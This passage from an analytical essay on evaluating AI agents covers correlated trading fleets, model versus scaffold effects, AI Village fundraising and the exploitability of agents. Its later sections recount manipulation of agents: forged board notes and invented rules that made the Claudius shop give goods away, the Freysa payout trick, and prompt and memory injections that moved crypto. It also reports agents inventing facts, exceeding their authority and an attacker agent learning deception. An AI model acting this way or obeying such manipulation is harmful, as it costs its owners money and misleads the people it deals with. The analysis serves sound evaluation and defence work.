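where σ² is the variance of one agent's errors and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as agents are added. The second does not. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent agents that would be equally informative:

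effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.1, 3,505 agents provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, they provide about as much as 97. In analyzing its second fleet, DXRG treated positions opened on the same day as independent, although they share the same market. It later found that this had made its error margins about 2.5 times too narrow, and that its 6,400 positions held roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

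The problem is much smaller when comparing vaults with different slider settings. If both groups trade at the same time, a market crash hits both, and most of its effect cancels in the comparison. Thousands of copies are therefore good for measuring what a slider does, but they provide poor evidence of whether Qwen3 can make money trading memecoins, because they all traded during the same three weeks.

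Mixing models helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 made-up trading situations and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were so correlated across models that averaging any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single one. More capable models agreed more with each other, whether or not the same company had made them. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found more diversity among three small, older models. When they announced that a simulated company was issuing new shares, agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders, and agents in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders. Only four of 30 mixed markets were entirely one-sided.

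People also pile into memecoins, so herding is not unique to AI. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic experiment with language models and found that the models herded less than the human professionals had. DX Terminal Pro had no human traders for comparison. Its agents did not always move together, since 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying the same token that others were selling. Different settings and holdings were enough to make copies of one model trade in opposite directions.

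Barton and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the rush into FEET. Copies of the model may have reacted alike to the same prices, or early purchases may have led the others to buy. DXRG's logs could help distinguish these explanations. If fresh copies were shown the market as it stood just before the rush and most chose FEET, the shared model and prompt would explain most of the rush. If few did, the agents' effect on one another would be the more likely cause.

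### The builders' claim

Barton and colleagues conclude that reliability depends on the whole system, not only on the model. This is well supported, since enforced limits hold whichever model an agent runs on. The follow-up makes the stronger claim that the rest of the system shaped behaviour more than the model's reasoning did.

DXRG has an interest in this being true, because it builds the machinery. Users needed one of its digital collectibles to take part, according to its launch announcement (DXRG, 2026). A week later, with $6.1 million deposited, DXRG (2026) advertised the event in a second press release with the line "Same AI model for everyone—strategy is the only edge". But the company has also published much that makes its product look bad, including its users' losses, the lack of any edge and its withdrawal of three earlier findings.

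In the follow-up, DXRG also tested the effect of swapping models by replaying 416 situations from the second fleet to Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models. All three fell short of the best available result by about 2.6%, with no measurable difference between them, although running Claude cost $203.61 and the cheaper Qwen model $8.25. The models' picks were no better than chance. If nobody can predict the next few hours of crypto prices from the information in the prompt, a strong model and a weak one will score the same. DXRG takes the result as a reason to work on the scaffold and on training its own model, but the test provides little evidence about tasks where skill can affect the outcome.

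In programming, where the model's effect can be separated from the scaffold's, the model matters far more. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed public results from two sets of programming and computer tasks. Across all the results from one set, SWE-bench Verified, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the differences in ability. However, most of the models had appeared in only one scaffold, so their effects could not be separated from the scaffold's. When Bulut kept only models and scaffolds that had each appeared in several combinations, the scaffold's share fell to 14%.

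Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, reached the opposite conclusion about trading. They ran five models in each of four scaffolds for two months, with live prices and simulated money, and found that the scaffold made more difference. Their published returns on Tesla shares allow a rough version of the same calculation:

| Results | Model | Scaffold | Combination of the two, and chance |
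|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs (Bulut) | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 overlapping runs (Bulut) | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Return on Tesla, 20 runs (from Qian and colleagues) | 4% | 71% | 25% |

The Tesla figures show which part of the system determined the bet, but they don't measure skill. Tesla rose 47% in those two months. One scaffold lost 29.15% with all five models, so it must have bet against the stock regardless of the model. Another gained 25% on average. If Tesla had fallen, the scaffold's share might have been just as large, with the winners and losers reversed. The programming results are biased too, because they include models from several years, and a wide range of models makes the choice of model look important.

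### A design that would separate the parts

A fair test would run every model in every scaffold, several times each. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks and splits each score into

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect + run-to-run variation

The pair effect is the extent to which a scaffold suits one model better than another. To estimate it, researchers have to swap models under a fixed scaffold and also swap scaffolds under a fixed model. Qian and colleagues' results show that swapping models under only one scaffold can mislead. One scaffold lost 29.15% with every model tested, while in another, TradeAgent, the return on Tesla ranged from −38.72% with GPT-4.1 to +21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

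Repeated runs matter here as much as they do in trading. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold altered one model's score by up to four tasks. But a different model solved 11 tasks in one run and 13 in an exact repeat with the same scaffold, so noise could account for about half of a four-task gap.

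For a real-money version, an operator might test four models with three scaffolds, using ten accounts per combination and putting $1,000 in each account, for a total of $120,000 at risk. The operator would have to assign the owners' instructions at random, or one model could end up with the better users. The operator should also apply the same rules for human help to every account and record each intervention. The operator would also need to spread the accounts over separate periods and, in a market as small as DX Terminal Pro's, over separate markets, so that one combination's trades don't change the prices the others face.

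Tuning is harder to make fair. DXRG spent three weeks fitting its prompt to Qwen3, so a rival model using that prompt would start at a disadvantage. Bulut suggests running every new model in one fixed reference scaffold, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. Operators could also compare models after giving each the same number of hours of tuning, which is closer to what a company would do before trusting an agent with its money.

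Comparing models on profit would be slow, as in any trading contest, but DXRG could compare them on rejected orders, invented rules and ignored instructions without risking any money. It could start by replaying its prompts to several models, with the sentence about fees in paragraph 8 and then in paragraph 1. If the rate rose from about 3% to about 74% for every model, prompt order would be a general problem for builders to solve. If it rose that much only for Qwen3, a large part of what DXRG fixed in its scaffold was a weakness of the model it had chosen.

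## Fundraising: the agent's ability and the donors' curiosity

Donors often care who is asking for money, while traders in a crypto market rarely care whom they trade with. In the AI Village, which AI Digest streams live on its website, several agents each get a computer and share a group chat. AI Digest has twice told agents there to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. Four agents raised $1,984 in spring 2025, and much more capable agents raised $510 a year later.

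Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, suggests that the second drive raised less mainly because people were less excited to follow along, and doesn't conclude that the newer models are worse fundraisers. Lower excitement is a plausible explanation, but so much else changed between the two drives that the totals can't confirm it.

### Totals and dates

In 2025 the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984 that some accounts round up to $2,000. The 2026 money went to Doctors Without Borders. The main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), had a goal of $5,000 and shows $505 from 16 supporters, whereas AI Digest reports $510 from 17 donors. According to an update by Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), the agents' own total combined two donation sites, so one $5 gift on the second site would explain the difference.

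Different accounts give the length of the first drive as 30 days, 38 days or 66 hours. It ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025, which is 38 calendar days, but the agents did not work every day. At about two hours a day, 66 hours comes to 33 working days, close to the 30 that Tekofsky gives.

The second drive began on the project's anniversary, 2 April 2026. Its first deadline was 10 April, but it continued until staff announced the next goal on 27 April. By then the agents were running four hours each weekday. If they worked on all 17 weekdays, they had 68 hours, almost the same as the year before. On that estimate, the earlier agents raised about $30 per hour and the later ones about $7.50.

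The second group was larger, though perhaps by less than its publicity implied. The agents' early posts credited 12 agents, but *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), an appeal by one of the agents, listed a team of four. Two more agents joined near the end. Meanwhile, agents in a second chat room were playing a role-playing game.

For nearly two weeks, the agents were also wrong about how much the previous year's agents had raised. They had seen $232 on a page belonging to one of the 2025 agents and taken it for the total, so on 10 April they announced that their $235 had beaten the record. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, corrected them on 14 April, when they had $300. They raised another $210 in the remaining two weeks, so the higher target doesn't seem to have sped up donations.

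### From mosquito jokes to 187,270 comments

The 2025 agents quickly chose Helen Keller International after looking at cost-effectiveness figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. They later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors who could not give to a US charity, according to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that it may contain mistakes.

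Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up a donation page on JustGiving, opened a Twitter account, sent a press release and held a public question-and-answer session. Its most popular posts were parodies in which mosquito executives panicked about donations for malaria prevention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a JustGiving page at the same time but failed. The agent running on OpenAI's o1 posted comments on Reddit to build enough reputation to make appeals there, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot.

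Ordinary office software caused much of the trouble. Several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient field, and agents often couldn't open one another's files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and invented an address for it. The agents also wrote planning documents, progress trackers and reports when they could have been asking for money, and staff eventually had to urge them to do something else.

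The 2026 agents produced far more. They built 29 campaign pages, made two YouTube videos and wrote a quiz and a memory game about Doctors Without Borders. They also wrote a guide to employers' donation-matching schemes and offered code reviews in return for donations. But they directed most of their promotion at other AI agents. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds the year before.

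Other agents have no money of their own, but they might pass an appeal on to somebody who does. One supporter suggested the line "Tell your human to donate to MSF", and the agents used it. At least one gift came jointly from a Claude agent and the person it worked for.

### What people contributed

In 2025, anyone could write in the agents' chat. Visitors pointed out mistakes, including the invented email address, and kept the agents company. They also wasted a lot of the agents' time by getting them to play Wordle, watch cat videos, build an arcade game and write maths exercises in Spanish. Staff introduced moderation earlier than they had planned. Visitors may have wasted about as much time as they saved, but the chat also gave people a reason to come back, and Tekofsky reports that viewers were the main source of donations.

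AI Digest had closed the chat to humans by 2026, but a supporter called Minuteandone still found ways to advise the agents. GPT-5.4 had assumed it could not open a YouTube channel until Minuteandone told it otherwise. Minuteandone also suggested making a game and noticed that links under the videos were cut off. The agents acted on this advice within minutes, which is a useful skill, but they had missed all three points themselves.

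Donors' messages suggest that some gave more because of the agents than because of the charity, Doctors Without Borders. One called the agents "precious", another wrote that anything that thinks is a brother, and a third sent them a poem. A couple also praised the charity. People who leave messages may be unusually fond of the agents, so these few messages can't show why all 17 donors gave.

### Four changes at once

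The sum that a fundraiser brings in can be broken down as

money raised = people reached × share who give × average gift

The 17 donors in 2026 gave $30 on average. At that average, the 2025 total would have required about 66 donors. If the standard deviation of the gifts was about equal to their average, the standard error of the gap between the two totals would be roughly $390. The actual gap was $1,474, nearly four times that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it unless a few large gifts made up much of the 2025 total.

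Ability, audience, rules and novelty can each affect the number of people reached and the share who give. As a simple model, treat each change between the two years as a multiplier:

ability × audience × rules × novelty = 510 / 1,984 ≈ 0.26

The totals fit equally well whether the new agents were twice as good at fundraising or half as good. In the first case, the other three changes together must have cut the result to 13% of what it would otherwise have been, and in the second, to about 51%.

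The rules changed because of an earlier experiment. On Christmas Day 2025, when the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, one of them emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) includes Binksmith's response that staff had since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

During the 2026 fundraiser, the ban also covered posting on websites that had not invited the agents. In *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) describes cancelling a planned appeal on the forum Indie Hackers and turning to sites that welcomed agents. Staff later added a tool for requesting permission to contact people, but a bug lost the first day's requests. Tekofsky attributes the focus on other AIs to a habit the agents picked up the week before, but the ban must have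 encouraged it. Some of the blame still belongs to the agents' judgement, because the ban did not require them to write 187,270 comments.

Another AI Village project hints at how the agents do without an interested audience. In October 2025, according to AI Digest, they emailed more than 50 charities and similar organisations about a tool for finding poverty benefits and got no replies. The emails didn't ask for donations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the 2025 fundraiser owed much to people who were already watching.

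*My pitch for the AI Village* defends the project as a "qualitative benchmark" and compares it to a set of images that successive versions of an image generator made from the same prompt. Those images are comparable because the prompt stays the same, but a second AI fundraiser can't repeat the conditions of the first, because the public has already seen it.

Comparisons within a single year are more reliable. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the same JustGiving page at the same time, under the same rules and before the same audience, and only one succeeded. Audience and novelty can't explain that difference, though one attempt each isn't much evidence.

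### What a fair comparison would need

A charity could randomly divide people who had agreed to receive its appeals into three groups. The 2025 agents would write to one group, the 2026 agents to another and a human team to the third. All three teams would get the same working hours, budget, donation page and limits on contacting others. The human team would also have to start with new accounts and avoid asking friends, since human fundraisers could easily raise more than $510 from people they already know.

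This would take a much larger audience than the AI Village seems to have had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the share who give, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the average share who give and d the difference between two groups. Telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 1.5% takes about 7,900 people per group, or nearly 24,000 in all.

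A baseline without fundraising would be easier to run. AI Digest could put a donation button next to the livestream while the agents worked on something unrelated, such as their role-playing game. If viewers gave $400 in a month anyway, a campaign that raised $510 would have added only about $110.

The hardest thing to control is the donors' knowledge that an AI is asking, which could lead them to give out of curiosity. Researchers could send two groups the same letter, written by an agent, and tell only one group that an AI wrote it. The difference in gifts would measure the effect of telling donors, which might well be negative.

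Donors give their own money, and some would object to an appeal from an AI if they knew its source. The AI Village's agents have usually been open about being AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as an AI agent in its appeal to readers of a forum and called the campaign an experiment. Hiding an AI's role from donors would be more troubling if the agent also got its facts wrong. Willison cites AI Digest's finding that most of the roughly 300 emails its Claude agents sent in two weeks of 2025 contained errors or made-up claims, although most of the addresses were made up too.

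Even disclosed appeals can mislead. The 2026 agents put a thank-you generator on their campaign site, and Minuteandone complained that it felt like lying because the notes were not personal and did not come from the agents. The agents then changed it.

Researchers would deceive donors least by recruiting people who know that an AI wrote some of the appeals but not which ones. They could give each participant $20 to keep or donate, and reveal afterwards which appeals the AI wrote. But people may be more generous with money they have just been given, and knowing that they are in a study may make them suspicious of every letter. Alternatively, the charity could send the agent's letters in its own name after a staff member has checked them. Readers don't usually expect to know who drafted such letters, so this seems much less deceptive than inventing a human fundraiser. An agent that chats with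 donors under a human name would still be deceiving them.

Experiments could also keep the label. If AI fundraisers have to identify themselves in practice, the relevant measure is how much they can raise when donors know they are AIs. Repeating the appeal with new groups over several years would show whether donors' curiosity wears off.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a more famous case that involved far more money, though the agent acted far less independently. It is an account on X that posts crude jokes and odd philosophy generated by a version of Meta's open model Llama. Andy Ayrey, a web designer and artist in New Zealand, built it in 2024 and trained it partly on his conversations with Claude. Helm reports that it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began to follow it and joke with it that summer.

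The account posted that it wanted money for its own computer, among other things, and shared a bitcoin address. On 9 July, Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes him calling the payment an "unconditional research grant" to the bot "and its creator". Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that the money really went to Ayrey, and that both men played up the bot's independence for fun.

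In October, an anonymous person created a memecoin named GOAT, after an obscene internet image that Truth Terminal often posted about, and tagged the bot's account. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin. A widely shared post then led many readers to think that an AI funded by Andreessen had created it. GOAT doubled in value by the end of that day and reached a market value of $300 million within the week. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, also attribute the coin to an anonymous developer.

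| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the posts | The model, with Ayrey choosing among its outputs |
| Opening the bitcoin wallet | Ayrey |
| Asking for money | The bot's account, which Ayrey controlled |
| Giving $50,000 | Andreessen |
| Creating GOAT | An anonymous person |
| Endorsing GOAT | The bot's account |
| Pushing up the price | Speculators |
| Putting GOAT in the bot's crypto wallet | People who sent it as gifts |

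The $300 million was the coin's market value, not money the bot held. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and the price would collapse if everyone tried to sell. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* put the bot's wallet at more than $500,000. The wallet later passed $1 million, so people called the bot the first AI millionaire. But these holdings were mostly gifts of a volatile coin, and their value on paper is a poor guide to what Ayrey could have sold them for.

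Ayrey himself finds it hard to say where the agent is. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes picking promising branches of the model's text and developing them. He also says that the model's humour persuaded him to act on its behalf. Both can be true, since an editor can be won over by the material he is editing. But Ayrey's choices make it impossible to tell how well the model would have done by itself.

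### Is attracting attention a strategic ability?

There is a fairly strong case for counting the attention an agent attracts as part of its ability. A fundraiser has to anticipate whether people will watch, share and give, much as a poker player anticipates other players' choices. Charities, politicians and company founders all compete for attention, and people generally think their success depends partly on skill. An AI system that could reliably get people to fund it would also have real power, whatever their reasons for giving. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* reports that Truth Terminal pitched Andreessen a coin that only people who engaged with the bot could buy, and that users began seeking interactions with it. That at least resembles a strategy, although the coin that took off was somebody else's.

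On the other hand, an agent can attract attention without doing anything clever. Jackson Greathouse Fall's HustleGPT and Andon Market both drew wide attention largely because an AI was in charge. Selection is also a problem. Many people have built strange bots, and Truth Terminal became famous after one very rich man took an interest in it, so its success may owe as much to luck as a win in a trading contest does.

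The strongest evidence of skill would be an agent keeping people's attention after the novelty has gone, or winning it back by changing its approach. When donations slowed, the 2026 fundraisers tried new approaches, including games and videos, but few people came. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mosquito jokes are a better candidate for evidence of skill, because other agents had the same novelty and public that spring but could not keep a social media campaign going. To find out whether the jokes raised money, AI Digest would need to know which posts donors had seen before they gave.

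## Exploitability: how much counterparties can take

Office workers, journalists and crypto players have tried to persuade agents to hand over their money, usually for fun, a story or a prize. The AI Village's donors, by contrast, chose to give agents money.

### Observed losses as a lower bound

For an agent that runs a shop, exploitability is easiest to write from the customer's side:

exploitability(σ) = (max over τ of g(τ, σ)) − g*

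Here σ is the agent's strategy, τ is the customer's, and g(τ, σ) is the customer's average gain at the shop's expense. The last term, g*, is the most a customer could gain from an agent that plays soundly. Suppose a metal cube costs the shop $30 and a sensible shopkeeper would never sell it for less than $40. A customer who talks the agent down to $25 has taken $15, although the shop's accounts show a loss of only $5.

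The maximum covers every message a customer might write, so what real customers have taken is only a lower bound.

The bound can be far too low if the attacker is weak. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested an attacking program on a simple poker player that matches every bet and never folds. When the attacker could only match bets or fold, it won nothing, so that test alone would have made the player look unbeatable. When the attacker could also raise, it won 34 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). When it waited for more cards before raising, it won 49. The best possible opponent would win about 50.

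Results between good players are also a poor guide to exploitability. The three best programs in a 2016 poker competition beat one another by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of the three, along with some older programs, and found that all of them could lose several big blinds per hand. The same attack later failed against DeepStack. The *DeepStack* paper acknowledges that either DeepStack had much smaller weaknesses or finding them required a better attacker.

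The bound also applies only to average gains. A trick that takes $100 from an agent one time in ten earns an average of $10 per attempt, so a single success can make the agent look more exploitable than it is.

### An opponent trained on profit

A program can search for weaknesses more persistently than most customers would. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent bargained with six language models over how to split 100 points. Each side had costs of 30, so an even split left both with a profit of 20. If they failed to agree, both got zero. Software repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions, played several games with each version and kept the versions that earned the most, using only the attacker's profit as feedback.

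The two sides had 40 points of profit to share. Before this search, the attacker earned between 20 and 22 points on average, close to an even split. Afterwards it earned from 39 points against GPT-5.2 to 65 against the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Anything above 40 was a loss to the other side. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 5 points when its costs were 30, so it lost about 25 points, although it could have refused the deal and ended with zero. Five of the six models lost points on average.

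These averages come from 20 games per model. The GPT-5.2 average is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 25 to 53, but the rise against the other five models is too large to be chance. Nobody had told the attacker to deceive anyone, but it discovered on its own that it could probe for information, anchor the bargaining with its opening demands and make false commitments.

Wang and colleagues then turned the lost games into short rules and added them to the models' prompts, after which most of the old attacks failed. This is a practical way to strengthen an agent, but measuring how much a new attacker would get requires searching for new attacks against the strengthened agent.

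### Bargains, an election and 400 pounds of onions

Customers of Anthropic's office shop rarely needed such methods. In phase one, after some employees talked Claudius into offering discount codes, others used the codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. Landymore's *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known* cites a report in *The New Yorker* that a sale of tungsten cubes, from which customers could profit without lying, cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day.

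Claudius gave in to colleagues who asked for discounts, but Anthropic reports that it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. AI companies train their models to resist this kind of manipulation.

In phase two, staff tried to buy gold bars below market value. Underpricing gold is riskier for a shop than underpricing snacks, because employees want only so many snacks but anyone can resell gold at a known price. If an agent sells gold at $50 below the market price, a customer has a reason to keep buying until the shop runs out of money. Other employees persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji, which cost the shop nothing but showed how easily they could change its behaviour.

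Claudius once mistakenly announced that an Anthropic employee, Mihir, had been elected to run the business. Anthropic was holding a vote to name the new CEO agent, and Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius believed this without evidence. When the colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius seems to have confused naming the CEO with choosing one. The project's overseers had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash. The shop lost no money, but the CEO was supposed to approve every financial decision, so a thief in Mihir's position could have approved payments to himself.

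Claudius was equally trusting about a report of shoplifting. It asked what the thieves had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is well below California's minimum wage. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

A product engineer also asked Claudius to fix a price for a large amount of onions to be bought in January. Cash praised the idea and set out the terms. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions directly from a supplier, and the two sides would settle the difference between the January price and $0.65 per pound. If p is the January price, the shop owes

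payment = 400 × (p − 0.65)

and receives money if the result is negative. A rise of $0.30, to $0.95, would cost the shop $120. The most it could ever gain was $260, and only if onions became free, while its possible loss had no limit. It charged no fee for taking this risk.

A neutral bet on onion prices would cost the shop nothing on average, but the engineer could have gained an advantage by knowing more about onions or by exploiting Cash's message, which did not define the "actual price". If it meant whatever the engineer paid, he had no reason to look for a cheap supplier, and luxury onions at $3 per pound would have cost the shop $940. Cash cancelled the deal after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans contracts of this kind in the United States. The Act does not cover potatoes, so a similar contract for them might have gone ahead.

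### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

After months of such games, Anthropic's staff were losing interest in tricking the shop, so the company let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, using the set-ups from both phases. Claudius started with $1,000. According to Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a person had to approve its orders at first, and later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval.

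Claudius at first told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with it and, according to PYMNTS, persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". Claudius announced a two-hour "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All" in which everything was free.

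Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, needed less effort. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData, he told Claudius that it had broken a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut all its prices to zero. During the test it also bought wine, a live fish and the PlayStation a journalist had recommended for "marketing purposes".

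The CEO agent then restored the prices, and for a while Claudius turned down discounts and unusual requests. *This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything* quotes the Journal's account, in which Long next sent Claudius a document "proving" that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the paper's staff. She also forged board meeting notes saying that the board had suspended Cash's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Cash objected at first but gave way, and everything was free again. The test ended after three weeks.

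Reports of the loss differ. The *Journal*'s headline, reproduced in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, puts it at "Hundreds of Dollars". Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, and PYMNTS both put the machine more than $1,000 in the red, and Wilkins puts it about $1,000 in debt. The shop began with $1,000, so it lost about $2,000 if these figures describe its final balance, or about $1,000 if they describe the change in its balance. AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine* reports that Claudius spent more than twice its budget, which is compatible with either loss, depending on its sales. The shop therefore probably lost at least about $1,000, all the money it had been given, which would make the headline too low.

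Even $2,000 would be a weak lower bound on how much counterparties can take, because it comes to less than $30 per journalist and the journalists wanted a good story more than goods to resell. The organisers also influenced the total. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so a person presumably had to approve that order or make an exception to the $80 limit.

### Freysa

Players of the crypto game Freysa had a much stronger reason to try hard. Its developers launched it on 22 November 2024 with an agent, also called Freysa, that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to send the money to anyone. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and the first player to persuade it to release the money would win the whole pool.

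The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) describes a contest in which players paid to send messages to an AI agent, trying to persuade it to release a pool of money. The first message cost $10, and each one after that cost 0.78% more than the last, up to $4,500. The pool received 70% of the fees. Players posed as security auditors, made emotional appeals and argued that releasing the money would build trust between humans and machines. The agent turned down 481 messages. In the 482nd, a player known as p0pular.eth convinced it that its function for paying out money was meant for accepting donations, offered a donation, and won $47,316.05.

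195 people played. If the fees rose as advertised, they came to about $53,000, so the players as a group probably paid more than the winner received. Seventy per cent of that is only $37,000, so the rest of the prize may have come from money the developers put in at the start, or from a rise in the dollar value of the cryptocurrency.

The game was unusually open. Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect Freysa's instructions and source code. A player could therefore build a copy, practise on it cheaply and pay for a real message only once an idea worked. Most of the work that went into the attack may not appear in the 482 messages.

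In the second game, the developers capped the fee at $20 because the first game's prices had deterred people. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, a player won $12,920 in much the same way as in the first. The third game had a $20,843 prize for getting the agent to write "I love you", and the developers revealed its instructions gradually over seven days. Players won all three games, but the third is weaker evidence of exploitability because its players were trying to win the agent's affection, not to make it break a rule.

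### When an attack pays

If a message has a chance p of winning a prize R and costs c to send, it pays on average when

p × R > c, or p > c / R

The last message cost $444.36 according to Willison and $449.22 according to The Block. At the lower price, the sender needed a 0.94% chance of success to break even (444.36 / 47,316).

Only one of the 482 messages won, or about 0.2%. At that rate, a message was worth about $98 in expected winnings, so an ordinary player who paid $444 could expect to lose almost $350. Chance can't easily explain this gap. If every message had the same chance of winning, 481 failures in a row would make any chance above roughly 3/481, or 0.62%, implausible at the usual 95% level.

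Paying therefore made sense only if you thought your idea was at least four or five times as good as the average one so far. The fee discouraged casual players and favoured people with better ideas, but it also let in overconfident people and those willing to pay for fun. Late in the game, the fee and the prize were growing at nearly the same rate, so the break-even chance of winning hardly changed.

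The simple inequality leaves out the value of the time a player spends preparing, which adds to the cost and raises the break-even chance. It also leaves out the games' fallback rule, which generally gave a larger share of the pool to the last person to write before time ran out. A player might therefore have bought a message without expecting to persuade the agent.

### Cost to break

The $47,316 measures how much the winner took but not how difficult that was. *Approximate exploitability*, a paper on measuring exploitability in games, explains that a strong chess program that loses only to one very clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best opponent beats both every time. The paper suggests also measuring how much training an attacker needs.

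Computer security has a similar measure in money. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of finding and exploiting a weakness. He proposes estimating it with public rewards. If a company offers $10,000 for any way into its product and somebody claims it, the cost to break was probably no more than $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the same method for that price. If the company repairs every reported weakness and the claims then stop, the cost is probably above $10,000. The security company RSA used this reasoning when it offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its encryption keys.

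To avoid paying too much, the company can start with a low reward and raise it gradually. Someone who finds a weakness would like to wait for a bigger reward but risks losing it to another finder. The reward at which somebody comes forward is therefore a rough estimate of the cost.

Freysa's prize pool worked somewhat like such a rising reward. While it grew, each day without a winner was some evidence that the agent was hard to break. The first win put an upper limit of about $47,000 on the cost of breaking it. A similar trick won less than $13,000 in the second game, which lowered the limit. But by then players could study the first winner's method, and finding a method is usually most of the cost.

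An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence that an agent is hard to exploit when few people have tried for it. If an average message has a 0.2% chance of success, a hundred messages will all fail about 82% of the time, but ten thousand would succeed about twenty times on average. Freysa had 195 players in roughly a week, while a bank's customer-service agent could face more attackers than that in an hour.

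The best attackers may also stay away. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, notes that a reward will not attract people who can earn more by exploiting a weakness or selling it to criminals. Someone who knew a trick that worked on every agent running on a popular model would be foolish to reveal it in a public game for $47,000. The prize could then go unclaimed, making the agent look safer than it was. An unclaimed prize also partly reflects the trouble and risk of claiming it.

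Schechter suggests that a system costing $1,000 to break is safe enough to guard $100, provided that a thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. But a thousand agents that run on the same model with similar instructions may all fall for the same message. If each guards $100, an attack that costs $1,000 to develop could take up to $100,000.

A contest can pay for many successful attacks instead of one. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants shared $171,800 for making agents misbehave in 44 simulated situations over four weeks, with extra rewards for speed and for being first. The results give a success rate for each model and situation, whereas Freysa's first game gave a single yes or no. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it was because it joined late, after attackers had had time to learn.

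### Theft and error in crypto wallets

An agent with its own crypto wallet is an attractive target because blockchain payments are very hard to reverse. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) describes attacks on such agents, including two successful transfers. A prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in text the agent reads, led to a transfer on Ethereum's main network, where coins have real value. A memory injection, which plants a false entry in the agent's stored notes, led to a transfer on a test network. Both were demonstrations by researchers, but a thief could use the same methods.

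A false memory can be worse than a false message because the agent may consult it in later conversations with other people. In a harmless case at the office shop, Claudius invented a meeting with a security team, which ended up in its notes and affected what it told staff.

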